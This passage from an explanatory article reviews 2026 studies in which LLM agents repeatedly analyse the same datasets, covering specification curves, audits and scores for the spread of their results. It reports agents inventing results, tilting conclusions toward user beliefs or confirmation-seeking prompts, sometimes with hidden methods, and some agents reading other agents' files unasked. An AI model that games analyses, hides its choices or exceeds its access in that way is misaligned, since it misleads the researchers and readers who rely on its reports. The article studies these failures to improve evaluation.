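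Analysts can also express the same result in different ways. Suppose darker-skinned players get four red cards per 1,000 games and lighter-skinned players get three. One analyst reports a difference of 0.1 percentage points and another reports an odds ratio of 1.33. An evaluator who compared the two numbers directly would wrongly conclude that the analysts disagree.

Fixing the estimand removes both problems, so any remaining differences come from the methods. However, the test then no longer covers one planning decision, the choice of estimand.

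### Nearly 5,000 AI analyses

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed the estimand for three questions: the red-card question, whether AI tools slow programmers down (using data from a randomised trial), and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their political labels more closely. Four models, two Claude and two Qwen, analysed each dataset under five prompts, for a total of 4,946 runs.

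An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then audited the full record of every run and passed 67% of them. It rejected runs for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. The model was also one of the analysts, so it may have been lenient towards work in its own style.

| Prompt | What it told the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
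| Standard | Nothing about whether the hypothesis is true | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and a journal article depends on this analysis | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, by whatever means, without mentioning this in the report | 57% |

Even among runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues display them in a specification curve, which plots the estimates from lowest to highest, each with its confidence interval. A grid below the curve marks the choices behind each estimate, such as control variables or survey years. If most of the low estimates share a choice that the high ones lack, that choice probably affects the estimate.

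A small specification curve for the fitness-watch user would have three points: a 25% fall in daily steps if unworn days count as zero, a rise of about 8% if those days are filled in with the September average, and a 12.5% rise if they are left out. Counting unworn days as zero is a mistake, so including that result would exaggerate the real uncertainty. An audit is meant to remove such analyses before anyone interprets the spread.

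The prompts had a large effect on the conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strong confirmation-seeking prompt than with the negative prompt, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming question. The audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Support differed much less between the negative and positive prompts, so an instruction to search for support mattered more than a stated belief.

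The confirmation-seeking prompts were extreme, telling the agent to try many methods, use one-sided tests and present the most favourable defensible analysis. The results show how far a determined user can push an agent. An ordinary request would probably have much less influence.

### Can a belief alone change the result?

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a larger effect from belief alone. They gave agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the immigration data, a short statement of a pro- or anti-immigration belief, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with the pro-immigration prompt tended to report that immigration increases support for social policies, and those with the anti-immigration prompt tended to report the opposite. The average gap was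 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. The gap was similar when the researchers fixed the estimand in advance.

In the first round, agents assigned pro-immigration and anti-immigration beliefs got nearly identical results, but they then reacted differently to the same evidence. When simple models showed a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent took this as consistent evidence for the effect, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and added controls for them. At the end, both kinds of agent also tended to choose a result that fitted their assigned belief. A smaller gap between the two groups remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes.

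An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports on this and three other questions. A majority of the human reviewers found no major error in 78% of the reports in a sample of 40. But the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, so their approval is limited evidence that an analysis was sound.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result with newer models. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on the same immigration question, 20 times for each prompt. Adding an anti-immigration belief to the prompt hardly changed either agent's average estimate.

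The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models that an agent fitted, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one it chose to report, so only the second study could detect bias in that choice. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt.

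In another test, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table compares the individual estimates with the agents' overall conclusions.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary prompt | 18.7% | 10% |
| Claude Code, told to select supporting results | 26.0% | 90% |
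| Codex, ordinary prompt | 23.4% | 15% |
| Codex, told to select supporting results | 24.7% | 25% |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its conclusions nearly reversed. In 12 of its 20 runs under the new prompt, it did not specify in its plan what evidence would count as support, and in at least ten of those runs it concluded in favour of the hypothesis. An evaluator who compared only the estimates would have missed the change. Requiring the agent to state a decision rule before it sees any results would make such a change easier to detect.

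### Trading volume in dollars or shares

Gao and Xiao ran 150 Claude agents on ten years of trading records for a large US stock-market fund. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, including whether trading volume had risen or fallen.

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true, because people can trade fewer shares and still spend more if prices rise. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so significance could not show which measure suited the question.

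The choice of measure explained 95% of the variance between agents:

share explained = variance between the groups / total variance

Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares. If the other 90 all used dollars, the variance between the two groups is 0.4 × 0.6 × 10.7², or about 27.5, where 10.7 is the gap between 6.1 and −4.6. If that is 95% of the total variance, all the other choices together account for about 1.4.

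The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, was 10.69 percentage points across all the agents but no more than 0.25 among agents that used the same measure. An answer key based on dollars would have marked 60 agents wrong.

Trading volume is the clearest case. The table compares it with three of the other hypotheses.

| Subject | Most important choice | Variance explained | Interquartile range, all agents | Range with that choice fixed |
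|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or shares | 95% | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) | Logarithms or original values | 88% | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Market efficiency | Ignoring or keeping the sign of a correlation | 17% | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Realised spread (a measure of trading costs) | How to weight trades | 14% | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 |

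For the last two subjects, no single choice explains most of the disagreement, so a clearer question would settle less of it.

### Do agents explore as widely as people?

In some ways, the agents explored less widely than the finance teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none tried the method based on relative changes that 58% of the finance teams had used. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions to the agents may have encouraged trend lines.

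The choice of model also mattered. All the agents based on Opus 4.6 measured market efficiency with one kind of statistic, while 87% of those based on Sonnet 4.6 used another. In a smaller test with OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 agents measured trading volume in shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. Someone who had run only Codex might have concluded that the answer was nearly certain. Agreement between copies of one model may therefore reflect their tendency to choose the same method.

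Alizadeh and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about diversity. In 20 runs each, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from 20 human teams. No agent specification exactly matched a human one. But the number of estimates is a weak measure of diversity, because an agent can repeat one idea with small changes. Two typical Codex specifications shared 70% of the choices found in either, compared with about 45% for two typical human ones. Both agents also varied their choice of countries less than the human teams did, although they planned some checks that no human team had named.

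Agents may disagree on much the same studies as people do. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) compared reanalyses of published studies by language models and by people. The models came close to the original result in 65% of the studies and people in 66%, and the spread of the models' estimates generally followed a pattern similar to that of the human estimates.

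### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao also tested whether AI reviewers could help the agents settle on the best method. Each agent received two written reviews from other agents and revised its work. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis.

The agents then read the five top-rated reports and revised again. This shrank the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that had converged on the same kind of measure, though the spread across all agents did not always shrink. Much of the convergence appears to have been imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had been persuaded by a good argument for one measure, most switches should have gone in the same direction.

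In early trials, some agents also found and used other agents' files, though nobody had asked them to compare work. The researchers therefore isolated each agent for the main experiment. Agreement between agents is hard to interpret as evidence without knowing whether they could see one another's work.

### Choices that checklists miss

To explain disagreements, researchers need to know what each analyst chose. Many use a fixed checklist, which leaves out any choice its designers didn't expect. Bertran and colleagues extracted 1,120 choices from 207 of their red-card analyses, and a third of the choices fit none of the categories on their list.

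*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead builds a list of decisions from the analysts' code. It uses language models to find each decision in the code and merge different descriptions of the same one. It then groups alternatives into a "fork" if one analyst could not sensibly do both in the same script. For example, treating skin tone as a continuous score and splitting players into two groups belong to the same fork, because an analyst has to choose between them. Controlling for a player's position is a separate decision.

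They applied the system to 204 of the AI analyses and 19 of the original human ones. It found 3,946 individual decisions, which it reduced to 777 options at 317 decision points. About 60% of the most frequently reached decision points were missing from the earlier checklist. About 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, although this figure depends on which model reads the code.

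Most forks were rare or had one dominant option. To find the ones that divided analysts, the researchers calculated the effective number of options:

effective options = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each p is the share of analyses that chose an option. An even split between two options gives 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.22. Only 17 forks had a value above 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses. They included how to handle players without a skin-tone rating and how to calculate standard errors. The standard-error method was the choice most strongly associated with whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis, but the researchers did not assign choices at random, so the association does not prove that the method changed the conclusions.

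The total of 317 is approximate, since repeated runs on identical input found between 281 and 317 forks. The common forks were more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses reached in one full run appeared again in another. The 19 human analyses are too few to show whether people and agents favour different options.

### Useful uncertainty or cheap selective reporting?

A reader who sees only one analysis can greatly underestimate how uncertain the result is. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications for the immigration question, all of which had passed an AI review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

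Running an analysis many times can also show that its result is stable. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them fill in the details the team had not recorded. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the missing details mattered little in that case.

But the same method makes it easy to hide unwanted results. About 29% of the 4,392 specifications gave a positive estimate. Someone who wanted a positive estimate and tried ten specifications at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.71¹⁰). At about 1.6 cents per specification, the search would cost about 16 cents. The estimate might not be statistically significant, but its author could publish it with a reasonable explanation of the method, and reviewers could not know about the other nine.

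Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on whether readers can see every run. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing a specification curve and the exact prompts with any AI-generated analysis. This would help, but a dishonest user could run 200 analyses and publish a curve of the 50 most favorable. Deciding the number of runs in advance and having someone else keep the records would make that harder.

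### Scoring a distribution of analyses

One way to score a conclusion is to count how many sound analyses support it. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published studies. For each study, one agent listed possible choices, another rejected invalid ones before anyone had seen an estimate, and a program ran a selection of the remaining combinations. The score, called the survival rate, is:

survival rate = valid specifications with the published direction and p < 0.05 / all valid specifications

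In one study, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30% were statistically significant. The conclusion depends on how the outcome is defined, since 58% were significant with the published definition and 2% with an alternative. The median cost was $56 per study.

A high survival rate does not guarantee a sound conclusion. In another study, 91 of 192 specifications survived, but 90 of those 91 also found an apparent effect before the treatment happened. The rate also depends on which statistical test the agents consider valid. For one study, the rate was 0% with the test the original agents chose and 38% with the test a different model preferred.

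Miao and colleagues instead score how unusual one reported result is. Their m-value is:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ t, share with a result ≥ t)

If 15 of 1,000 valid analyses gave a result at least as low as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.015, or 0.03. About 5% of results drawn at random from the same set of analyses would have an m-value below 0.05. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the results that human teams had reported were below that threshold.

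This excess could be a sign of selective reporting, but people may also have used good methods that the agents rarely tried. About 20% of the human specifications used methods absent from the agents' analyses. Even the best analysis can have a low m-value. If 98 of 100 agents counted the fitness watch's unworn days as zero, and the reviewers missed the mistake, the two agents that excluded those days would have an m-value of 0.04.

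An evaluator can score an agent, rather than a single conclusion, by running it many times on the same question and reporting the share of valid analyses, the spread of the estimates, the range of methods, and how much the conclusions change when the user expresses an opinion. The evaluator can also compare the results with those of human teams, but matching their spread should not be the goal. An agent that found a significant effect in 69% of its red-card analyses would match the 29 teams, but it would be more useful if it stated in each report which choices could change the answer, and a rubric could give points for that.
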